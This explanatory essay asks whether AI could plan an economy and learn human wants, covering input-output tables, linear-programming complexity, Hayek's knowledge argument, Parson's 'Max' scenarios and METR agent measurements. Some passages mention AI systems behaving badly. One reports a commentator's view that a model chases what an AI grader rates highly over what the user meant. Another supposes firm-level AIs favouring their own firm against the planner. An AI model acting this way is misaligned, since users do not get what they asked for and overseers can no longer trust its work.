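# Whether AI could run most of human society, and what it would need to understand human wants

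## What it would mean for AI to run a society and know what people want

To supply a city with bread, people have to decide how much wheat to plant, which mills get the grain, whether the ovens use gas or electricity, how many loaves will be white and how many rye, which districts get a bakery, and what a loaf costs, which in practice determines who goes without. Bakers can change these decisions by dropping rye, shoppers by no longer buying it, and parliaments by subsidising flour. In most countries, millions of people make these decisions separately, and prices, contracts and laws coordinate them.

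Whether artificial intelligence could take over most of this, for bread and everything else, depends partly on general AI, meaning an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. It also depends on whether such a system could find out what people want. Anyone who plans a city's bread supply has to know how much bread the inhabitants want, what kind, and what they would give up to get it. A system that calculated perfectly but got this wrong would still deliver the wrong amount or kind of bread.

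Here, "most of a society" means production, services and culture. Production is the making of physical things, such as wheat, ovens and buildings. Services are work that one party does for another, such as delivery, nursing, teaching, banking and public administration. Culture is what people make for one another to read, hear, watch, believe and take part in. A bakery does all three when it sells a braided loaf over the counter for a religious holiday. The three differ in how easily people can check the results. A baker can weigh a loaf, but a school may wait years to learn whether its teaching worked, and nobody can measure whether a song was worth writing.

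### Doing the work, allocating resources, setting the goals

"Running" a society can mean at least three things. One is doing the work, such as driving tractors, kneading dough and keeping accounts. Another is allocating resources, which means deciding how much flour, labour and oven time go to bread and how much to cake, and who gets the output. A third is setting the goals, such as cheap bread for everyone, the best bread for those who care most, or less bread and more free time for bakers.

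An AI system could do all of a society's work without controlling how goods are allocated. In a bakery with no human staff, machines could mix, bake, deliver and file the tax return. If the owner still buys flour at the market price and bakes what customers pay for, shoppers' purchases and owners' decisions still determine how bread is allocated, as they did when people kneaded the dough. A central planner is one body, human or machine, that decides what an economy produces and who gets it. An AI planner could do the reverse of the automated bakery by sending orders to bakeries where people do all the baking, and so could a human one.

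Allocation and goals are harder to separate. Suppose a city council votes that every household should live within ten minutes' walk of fresh bread, and a computer works out where the bakeries go. The council has set the goal and the computer has allocated. But if the council asks only that the city be "well fed", it leaves open whether variety matters more than price, and whether the old should come before the young. A system that turns that instruction into delivery orders has to settle those questions, and to that extent it sets goals, even if nobody meant it to. In *AI #196*, the newsletter author thezvi describes a November 2026 dispute over "handoverism", about whether people who build very powerful AI could avoid handing over power to it. That dispute is mostly about goals, so evidence about how much work AI can do is only indirectly relevant.

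### What a want is

Suppose Dora, who stops at a bakery on her way home, would rather have rye than white bread, and white bread than none. A preference is a ranking like this of one outcome above another, and "want" is the everyday word for it. If someone asks Dora, she says she always wants rye, which is her stated preference. Her receipts show that she buys white bread three evenings out of five. An economist who infers a ranking from those purchases gets her revealed preference. The two conflict, perhaps because the rye sells out by six, or because she buys white for her children, takes the nearest loaf when she is tired, or likes to think of herself as someone who eats rye.

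A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Suppose Dora's gives rye 10, white bread 7 and no bread 0. The order of the numbers gives her ranking, but their sizes also affect what she chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one bakery always has white bread, and another has rye half the time and otherwise nothing. If Dora goes by the average, the first bakery is worth 7 to her and the second is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so she chooses the first. If white bread were worth 4 to her instead of 7, her ranking would be the same, but she would choose the second. A planner who knew only her ranking therefore could not tell which bakery to keep open.

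A policy is a full description of what someone would do in each situation. Dora's policy might be to buy rye bread if there is any and it costs less than four euros, white bread otherwise, and nothing on Sundays. It also covers situations she has never been in, such as a flour shortage. An observer sees only what she does in the situations she has faced so far. If AI reorganised society, she would face many situations in which nobody has observed her.

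### How language models learn from people

The AI systems at issue today are built around a language model, a program that produces text and that developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A model can better predict how a restaurant review or an angry letter to the council continues if it has picked up a good deal about what people like and resent. But pretraining does not make a model helpful. A model fresh from pretraining may well respond to a question with five more questions, because the text of a quiz page would continue that way.

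Preference training comes later and adjusts the model towards answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate higher. In the common version, called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. A separate model learns from many such picks to score any answer, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The scoring model is a reward function like Dora's, with answers in place of loaves. It is based on what raters thought of text on a screen, which is narrower than what they want from their lives or from an economy.

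### What AI agents can do now

An AI agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and takes many steps without approval for each one. The best-known measure of agents' ability is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). It is the time people typically take to complete tasks on which a model has a 50% success rate.

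METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits the logistic curve log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*, where *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, which occurs when log *t* = *a*/*b*. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

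The figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for its GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR (2026) put the doubling time over the whole series at 196 days, and more recent growth looks faster.

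It is hard to tell how much faster, because the test no longer measures the newest models reliably. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It is also unclear whether the time a task takes a human is a good unit for measuring progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

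For the question of running a society, the kind of task matters more than any of this. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. It says an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed in length, but nobody has measured a time horizon for running a city's bread supply.

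In November 2026 METR tried to measure the messier kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

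AI companies' own research is the only workplace with detailed records, and agents do worse there than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. A METR-style curve through the two October figures would put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a little over two hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google, 16 minutes at OpenAI after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark.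 Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and an expert who knows the project may need a tenth of the time that METR's contractors do, but Naam argues that the gap is wider than tenfold and growing.

Anthropic uses a different measure and says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, meaning it does large parts under close direction, but it does not work fully autonomously in any measured area. Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself, with Claude's help. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from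 its internal records, Claude investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

METR's researchers made a partial outside check. They spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model estimate they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they are right, the laboratory as a whole sped up far less on METR's measure. The researchers disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most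 informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also notes that the near-doubling was measured on well-specified tests.

People still direct the research and supervise the agents. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In the bakery example's terms, agents do a growing share of the work, while people still decide most of the allocation and the goals.

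AI ability is also uneven, and averages hide this. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. On thezvi's account, Claude and a human mathematician have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Yet in an early trial that Toner recalls in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Claude ran a shop and sold metal objects at a loss because it never looked up what they cost. Models can also be uneven in how well they understand what people want. Reviewing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted it to do. He thinks it is very good at pursuing whatever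 an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one commentator's judgment of one model, but if he is right, a model's problem-solving can improve without its understanding of what people want improving too.

### The main answers

Some people who think AI could run most of a society argue that planning an economy is a very large calculation, which today's computers and data make feasible. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reply in the long dispute over socialist planning. He argued that the facts a plan needs are scattered among people, and no one can collect them in one place. Other writers accept that AI may take over work, government and culture piece by piece, without anyone choosing a planner, and fear that people would lose their influence in the process.

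Some researchers propose that AI learn what people want by observing their behaviour and inferring the reward function behind it. Critics answer that the same behaviour fits many different combinations of wants and mistakes, so observation cannot show what people want without further assumptions. Others look to pretraining, because people have already written down a great deal of what they want and why. Some philosophers and AI researchers think preferences are the wrong target, because what people would choose can differ from what is good for them or what they owe one another.

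## The case that AI could compute an economic plan

Planning an economy takes so much arithmetic because most products go into making other products. Making more bread takes more grain, growing more grain takes more tractor fuel, and some countries make fuel from grain. A planner who counts only the loaves will run short of the goods needed to make them. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief worked out how to calculate all these requirements together, and the case for planning by computer still starts from his method.

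### Adding up what a plan needs

Leontief used an input-output table, which lists how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other. Suppose an economy makes only grain and fuel, and distils the fuel from grain. Its table, A, might look like this:

| | To make 1 tonne of grain | To make 1 barrel of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of grain | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Barrels of fuel | 0.4 | 0.1 |

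Each column is a recipe. A tonne of grain takes 0.2 tonnes of seed and 0.4 barrels of tractor fuel. A barrel of fuel takes 0.3 tonnes of grain to ferment and 0.1 barrels to heat the still. Households want 60 tonnes of grain and 30 barrels of fuel for themselves. Economists call this final demand, d = (60, 30). Total output, x, has to cover both what producers use up and what households want:

x = Ax + d

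The solution is x = (105, 80), meaning 105 tonnes of grain and 80 barrels of fuel. Farmers sow 21 tonnes of the grain (0.2 × 105) and distillers ferment 24 (0.3 × 80), which leaves 60 for households. Tractors burn 42 barrels of the fuel (0.4 × 105) and stills burn 8 (0.1 × 80), which leaves 30.

A computer can reach these numbers by repeated correction. It begins with an output of 60 tonnes and 30 barrels, as if production used nothing up. Making that much would use up 21 tonnes and 27 barrels, so it raises output to 81 and 57. Making this larger amount would use up 33.3 and 38.1, so it adds those to the original 60 and 30 to get 93.3 and 68.1. The gap between its figures and the correct ones roughly halves each round. The method works only if the economy can produce more than production uses up. If growing a tonne of grain took 1.2 tonnes of seed, for example, no harvest would be big enough.

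The equation takes d, the quantities people want, as given. If households would rather have 50 tonnes and 40 barrels, the same procedure gives an output of 95 tonnes and about 87 barrels, but the arithmetic can't show which plan is better.

### Adding limits and choices

Once d is fixed, Leontief's equation has only one solution, so the planner has no choices to make. The equation includes only one recipe per product, and the answer is 105 tonnes whether or not the country has the land to grow them. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich used linear programming to deal with scarce resources and competing uses for them. This method finds the best plan that the available resources allow, provided every relationship is linear, so that twice as many loaves take twice as much flour.

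The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a formula for the planner's problem in a reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012). The planner chooses outputs y to maximize v · y while keeping Cy ≤ r (one letter is changed from the original). The value of a unit of each output is v, the amount of each resource that a unit of each output uses is C, and the amount of each resource available is r.

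A bakery, for example, might have 100 kilos of flour and 150 minutes of oven time. A white loaf takes one kilo and one minute, a rye loaf takes one kilo and two minutes, and the planner values each white loaf at 3 and each rye loaf at 4. Making only white bread uses up the flour after 100 loaves, and making only rye uses up the oven time after 75. Either plan is worth 300, but the best plan, 50 loaves of each, is worth 350.

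If the bakery had one more kilo of flour, the best plan would be 52 white and 49 rye, worth 352, so the extra kilo is worth 2. If it instead had one more minute of oven time, the best plan would be 49 white and 51 rye, worth 351, so a minute is worth 1. These values are called shadow prices, and the calculation produces them along with the plan. They act like prices because a baker who knows them can make good decisions without seeing the rest of the plan. For example, a braided loaf worth 6 that takes one kilo and three minutes uses inputs worth 2 + 3 = 5, so she should bake some. A seeded loaf worth 4 that takes two kilos and one minute also uses inputs worth 5, so she shouldn't bake it.

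If the best plan leaves some of a resource unused, that resource has a shadow price of zero. A cap on pollution also has a shadow price, which is how much more the economy could produce if the cap were slightly higher. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, points out that this is the logic behind cap-and-trade schemes.

The planner still had to supply the 3 and the 4. Kantorovich avoided this by having planners fix the proportions of goods, say three nappies for every towel, and then make as many sets as they could. Shalizi objects that someone then has to choose the proportions. Voters could choose between summaries of several plans, but the officials who filled in the details would then be setting goals, as happens when the council asks only for a "well fed" city.

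### Replacing the market's trial and error

Bakeries find their prices by trial and error. If they sell out by noon, they charge more or bake more, and if loaves go stale, they charge less. Ludwig von Mises had claimed that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied by proposing that planners set prices the way bakeries do, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up.

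In an essay published posthumously in 1967, Lange claimed that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before electronics. He thought it had serious faults as a computer: it is slow, it can swing between boom and slump without ever settling, and each price change along the way makes some people richer and others poorer. He still did not want to abolish it, because some problems might be too large for any computer and socialist countries already sold consumer goods through shops. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, because prices reflect present conditions, which a large investment changes.

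Lange did not estimate how much calculation a real economy would need. Parson (2020) observes in *Max* that Lange, who claimed the calculation was feasible, and Friedrich Hayek, who claimed it was not, both relied on guesses about future technology.

*Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) proposes measuring costs in hours of labour. A product's labour value is the work that goes directly into it plus the work contained in everything it uses up. If a tonne of grain takes 4 hours of direct work and uses up grain and fuel that contain another 6 hours, its labour value is 10 hours. Workers would receive certificates for their hours, less a deduction for public needs, and exchange them for goods containing the same amount of labour. People would decide democratically how much labour goes to investment, public services and personal consumption, and shoppers' choices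 would guide which consumer goods get made.

All this requires solving Leontief's equation for the whole economy, which they take to have 10 million products, a figure for the Soviet Union. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* products, which would take a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. Repeated correction, as in the grain and fuel example, would take about three years if 20 rounds were enough. Almost all of the table is zeros, since a loaf of bread takes flour, salt and yeast but no ball bearings. If the computer stores only the inputs each product uses, about 100 on average, the time falls to 17 minutes.

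Cockshott's earlier *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a planning program that counts in natural units, such as tonnes and loaves, without money or labour hours. The program starts with target outputs and distributes existing stocks among industries at random. It finds the input that limits each industry and puts the surplus of every other input into a common pool. It then gives each product a score, which Cockshott calls harmony. The score is zero if output meets the target and slightly higher if output exceeds it. A shortfall lowers the score by the square of its size, so missing by 20% counts four times as much as missing by 10%. The program moves the pooled stocks to the industries that are doing worst, scales back the ones doing best, and repeats until the total score hardly improves, all before any real goods move.

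Cockshott estimated that planning for a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps, which was feasible on the fastest computers of the time. In trials on invented economies, industries converged on similar scores but left resources idle. He therefore added random disturbances to move the program out of mediocre plans that no small change could improve.

### How long the best plan would take to find

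Shalizi argues that finding the best plan for a whole economy would take far too long. For *n* variables and *m* limits, the best available guarantee is that the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to (*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε), where ε is how far from the best plan the planner will accept. If the number of limits grows with the number of variables, this is roughly *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

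In 2012 a good commercial program could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. That is about one variable for each distinct product in the Soviet Union in 1983, which the economist Alec Nove put at 12 million. But a plan must also distinguish a winter coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow, or some people will go without. With only a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables. Even if the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. If places and dates multiply the number of variables by nearer a million, the calculation grows by a factor of 10²¹, and hardware would need just over a century of doubling at its historical rate to make up for it.

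Faster computers have probably not solved this problem yet. Shalizi rounded a few minutes down to one second, which already allowed for about a decade of progress. His thousand years is therefore roughly the time a computer of the 2020s would need, if hardware kept improving at its old pace. However, his speeds come from 2012 software, and the formula gives an upper limit for every possible linear program, including very hard ones. A real economy might be easier to compute a plan for, but nobody has shown that it is.

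Accepting a rougher plan doesn't help much either. Computing time depends on the allowed error, ε, only through its logarithm, so settling for a plan within 10% of the best instead of 0.1% makes the calculation only three times as fast. Shalizi suspects that finding any plan above some acceptable standard would be about as hard as finding a nearly optimal one, because a planner could find the best plan by rerunning the same program with a higher standard each time. Planners could instead calculate only the shadow prices and let firms trade at them, but as far as anyone knows, that calculation takes as long as calculating the plan.

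Shalizi replies that the 17-minute calculation solves an easier problem. Adding up what a given plan requires is quick, but a search for the best plan would have to repeat that sum a great many times. He is a little unfair to Cockshott's earlier program, which does start from limited stocks and decide which industry gets them. But that program has only one industry making each product, in fixed proportions, and somebody else has to set the targets. In practice a bakery can use a gas oven or an electric one, and which is more efficient depends on how much gas and electricity are worth elsewhere.

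Planners could split the economy into parts and give each part its own processor. This would save an enormous amount of time if the parts hardly affected one another, but they all compete for the same workers, for example. Shalizi notes that a processor running without accounting for those connections behaves much like a firm, and that coordinating the processors through an exchange of prices and quantities produces something much like a market.

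Fixed costs make a plan even harder to compute. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few people are on board, so carrying half as many passengers costs more than half as much. No general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. Fixed costs also undermine the textbook proofs that markets reach the best outcome, because fixed costs tend to produce monopolies and to make results depend on which firm entered the market first.

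A better reply for the planners than any of the shortcuts is that they only need a plan that improves on what the existing economy produces. Nobody knows how far the existing economy is from the best possible plan. Cottrell and Cockshott add that anyone who says capitalism comes closer to the optimum first has to define the optimum, which would mean somehow combining everyone's wants into one measure. The thousand-year figure therefore rules out computing a fully detailed, provably near-optimal plan by the methods Shalizi considers, but a useful plan could still be possible.

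Capitalist economies also already contain a lot of planning. Managers allocate most resources inside firms by giving instructions, and Parson points to Amazon and other companies whose algorithms direct large supply networks. Shalizi accepts this and expects planning to spread as computers improve. But a company can judge its plans by profit, while a whole society has no agreed measure of that kind. Total profit would not work as the measure either, because the planner would also set the prices that determine it.

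### Control by quantities and control by prices

In his thought experiment about Max, an AI that runs the economy, Edward Parson assumes that computing power is no obstacle. In his scenario, consumers still choose what to buy, goods are still scarce, people still have limited money, and many of them work in firms.

In the version Parson calls Quantity Max, the AI sends each firm its workers and materials and tells it what to deliver, where and when. The quantities match perfectly, but a bakery manager can still use cheaper flour than the recipe requires, take some of the butter home, overwork the staff or pour waste into the river, as long as Max does not detect it. Economists call this an agency problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf has different interests from that person and information that person lacks. More computing power does not remove it. Max could issue more detailed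 instructions, but that would take away the manager's judgment, which was the reason for having a manager.

The argument depends on people, or other independent decision-makers, running the firms. With general AI, Max might run every bakery itself, without human managers. Parson considers firms run by separate AIs and thinks a version of the problem would remain, since a firm's AI might favour its own firm or disagree with Max about what is good for society. Workers who answered directly to Max would also still have their own interests. So his objection is strong against a planner that commands human organisations but weaker against one machine that does nearly everything, though building such a machine would be a much larger change than automating planning.

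Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide what to do. The bakery keeps at least part of its profit, so it has reason to waste less flour and bake bread that people like. But to set the right prices, Max needs data on resources, production methods and consumers' preferences that is as good as what markets reveal. Parson thinks much of it already exists in firms' sensors, accounts and sales records. He still calls data the weakest link in the thought experiment, and admits that people could dispute his optimism about getting honest reports and capturing skills that workers cannot put into words.

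His preferred version, Pigovian Max, takes its name from Pigovian taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy before they commit. A 3-euro loaf might cost 3.10 because the baker's gas oven emits carbon, while a training course for nurses might get a large subsidy. Max could also collect the tax at each stage of production, as governments do with value-added tax. If a firm charges too much because it has no competitors, Max would adjust prices to remove the extra profit, which would also give firms less reason to seek a monopoly.

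This version needs less information, because trade between buyers and sellers reveals most of it. It could still go wrong if the traders bargained less hard, or manipulated the first price, because they knew Max would change it afterwards. Parson suggests that Max could check some prices by working them out independently, but this would require collecting more of the data the scheme was meant to avoid. Pigovian Max is also far from central planning. The AI would use its unlimited computing power to correct prices that a market had found, and people would still decide what to make and buy.

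In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) limits planning in another way, by applying it only to basic goods. Every night a program would make a new plan from the day's stocks, factories' reports of what they need to produce different amounts, and what citizens say they want. It would group citizens into a few hundred consumption profiles. Scarce goods and most new products would still be sold on the market. An ordinary desktop computer solved Leontief's equation for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds. But the data were invented, and Samothrakis assumes that everyone who supplies information wants the plan to succeed.

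### A simulated contest between a planner and two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) describes a program that runs a planner and two markets in the same invented economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives a noisy estimate of demand, solves Leontief's equation and gives priority to essential goods. The ordinary market runs for ten rounds, in which firms produce more when prices exceed their costs, and prices rise when demand exceeds supply. The other market, a "meta-market", has smoother prices and a larger supply of goods from outside the firms. The program scores all three by their loss, a weighted total of eleven harms, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution.

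The planner's average loss over ten economies was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. It also came first in five test economies, with 25 different weightings of the harms, and in all of another hundred economies. A search for disruptions that would make the planner lose found none, though it ran for only 18 steps for each type of economy. In a simulated fuel crisis, about 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78% under the ordinary market.

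Fernández Salguero then explains why the markets did so badly. The program assigns 140 firms to 150 sectors at random, so some sectors get several firms and many get none. In a typical economy, 61 sectors (40.7%) have no firm, and no firm can move into them however high the price rises, but the planner sets a production target for every sector. Running a hundred more economies cannot correct this, because the program assigns firms the same way in all of them.

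The scoring also helps the planner. Unmet demand for essential goods is one of the most heavily weighted harms. The planner aims to meet at least 94% of demand for these goods wherever capacity allows, while the markets have no emergency reserves or rationing. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no test could have found any. It also counts everything the planner produces as available to households. In the grain example, that would be like counting all 105 tonnes toward the 60 that households want, even though farmers and distillers have used 45.

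Another difference favours the markets, whose firms can produce without buying the inputs listed for them in the table. Fernández Salguero still concludes that the design as a whole strongly favours the planner. The fuel crisis shows that a rule protecting essential goods can beat a market without such a rule, and a market with public reserves might have done as well. The results therefore cannot show that planning would beat real markets. But the program solved Leontief's equation for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, so the size of the table is no longer a good objection to a plan at that level of detail.

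The planner also got its information easily. Its estimates of demand were off by about 3% on average, and the program gave it the true input-output table, every sector's capacity, and slightly inaccurate data on each region's local conditions. In a real economy, somebody would have to collect all of that.

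## The case that no planner can gather the knowledge it needs

Every calculation in the case for planning starts from figures somebody has already collected, such as the 0.4 barrels of fuel that go into a tonne of grain. The classic argument against central planning is that nobody could collect enough such figures. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920 by asking the narrower question of how planners would know what anything costs.

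### Costs without prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns every farm, mine and factory and gives people coupons for consumer goods. He granted that people would trade these goods among themselves, perhaps with money, so that one cigar might exchange for five cigarettes. The state could watch these exchange rates and produce more of whatever people wanted most.

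The problem would arise with the machines, fuel and steel used to make other things. Because the state would own all of them, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Mises gives the example of a new railway. It would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would take labour, iron, coal and machinery. Where all these have prices, an accountant can add up the costs and compare them with the savings. The socialist state could list the hours and tonnes needed but would have no common unit for adding them up, so it would have to base its decision on a vague estimate.

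Prices also combine the judgments of everyone who trades. If a bakery can't earn enough to pay for its flour, someone else is probably making better use of it. Mises admitted that prices leave things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil, but he thought people could weigh such things directly.

He also objected to measuring costs in hours of labour, a method Cottrell and Cockshott would later propose. Suppose two products each take 10 hours of labour to make. One takes 8 hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The other takes 9 hours of direct work and one unit of the material. Counted in labour they cost the same, but if the material is scarce, the first product costs society more.

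Shadow prices are a better answer to Mises than labour hours. He wrote that a state might be able to value a machine by working out what people would lose without it, but he denied that it could express such values in a common unit. Linear programming shows that it can. In the bakery with two kinds of loaf, losing a kilo of flour lowers the total value of the bread by 2, and losing a minute of oven time lowers it by 1. Both are valued in the same unit as the bread, even though nobody has traded either. His conclusion that socialism is "the abolition of rational economy" is therefore too strong. But the calculation works only if the planner already knows how much flour and oven time each bakery has, what it can make with them, and what each loaf is worth.

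### Lange's imitation of a market

Oskar Lange tried to show that planners could manage with much less information. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), he thanked Mises for forcing socialists to face the problem and suggested putting a statue of him in the hall of the Central Planning Board. The economist Jacek Kochanowicz, in a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, summarises Lange's scheme as one in which people buy consumer goods in an ordinary market, the state owns the firms, and the board sets the prices of everything firms use.

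Managers must produce as cheaply as possible and choose their output so that the price equals the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A bakery that gets 3 euros a loaf keeps baking as long as the next loaf costs less than 3 euros to make. The board corrects its prices by trial and error, so it only has to watch for shortages and surpluses and doesn't need to know how each product is made.

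Lange thought this would improve on a real market because nobody would receive income from owning capital, so incomes would be more equal. But according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, he wavered throughout his life on whether socialism was feasible.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1940 that somebody would have to check the managers. Suppose a manager says her last loaf cost 2.90 euros. She may have followed the rules, or she may have wasted butter, a loss that a private owner would at least bear herself. To find out, an inspector would have to work out what a better manager could have done with the same ovens. Kochanowicz explains that Hayek expected this to take an enormous bureaucracy and asked what would motivate the managers or stop them cheating.

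### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek's best-known argument concerns the limits of what even honest managers could report. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he conceded that if one mind had all the relevant facts about resources and preferences, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic", but he denied that any mind could have them. He had already written, in his introduction to the 1935 essay collection *Collectivist Economic Planning*, that nobody in a competitive society deliberately solves the economic problem. People deal with their own affairs and competition produces some sort of solution, so there is no office whose records a planner could take over.

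A planner could get scientific knowledge by hiring experts. Hayek was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of spare stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A baker might know that the left oven runs hot, that the school across the road has a fair on Friday, and that the miller's driver will bring two extra sacks if someone phones before six.

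Hayek gave two reasons why a central office could not collect these facts. Statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Two sacks of flour count as two sacks, even if one is damp and the other is forty kilometres away. The facts also change quickly. A country's total bread output may look steady from week to week, but only because bakers and suppliers keep adjusting, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. By the time a report reached the capital and an order came back, the driver would have left.

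Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. A baker, unlike a planner, knows her own bakery, but she knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek thought prices gave her enough of the information she lacked. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. People who use tin then use less, and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. He accepted that real prices convey information imperfectly, and less well when they are slow to change.

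Hayek also said that even a single mind with all the facts would need numbers like prices, so that it didn't have to rework the whole plan after every small change. Shadow prices are numbers of this kind. He and the planners therefore agree that an economy needs prices, but disagree about whether a central office could get them right.

### Four claims about knowledge

People who cite the knowledge problem often run together four claims, and AI affects each of them differently.

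One obstacle is that knowledge is dispersed. A baker knows the flour is damp and a driver knows the road is closed, but neither knows both. Each could tell a planner if asked, and phones, sensors and cash registers have made this kind of knowledge far easier to collect than it was in 1945.

Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. A baker may feel when dough is ready without being able to write down a rule. A planner would learn little by asking her, though a machine might learn the skill by watching her handle a few thousand batches.

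A stronger claim is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade or experiment. Nobody knows how many customers would pay 5 euros for a braided loaf on a Tuesday until some bakery offers one, so better sensors can't collect this fact in advance.

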